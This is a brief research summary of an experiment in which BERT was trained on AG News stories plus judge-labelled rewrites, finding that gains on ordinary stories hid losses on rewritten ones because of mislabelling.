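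Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a test on ordinary texts can miss the harm done by training on mislabelled rewrites. They trained BERT on 500 AG News stories, and then on the same stories plus rewrites labelled by a judge. Across 35 combinations of rewriter and judge, adding the rewrites always improved accuracy on ordinary stories, from 77% to between 77% and 88%. But on rewritten stories labelled by readers, accuracy fell every time, from 31% to between 24% and 30%. One likely reason is that the judges often missed a change of topic, so many rewrites entered the training data with their old label. In the same experiment on film reviews, the rewrites improved accuracy on both kinds of text, so mislabelled rewrites don't always do visible harm.
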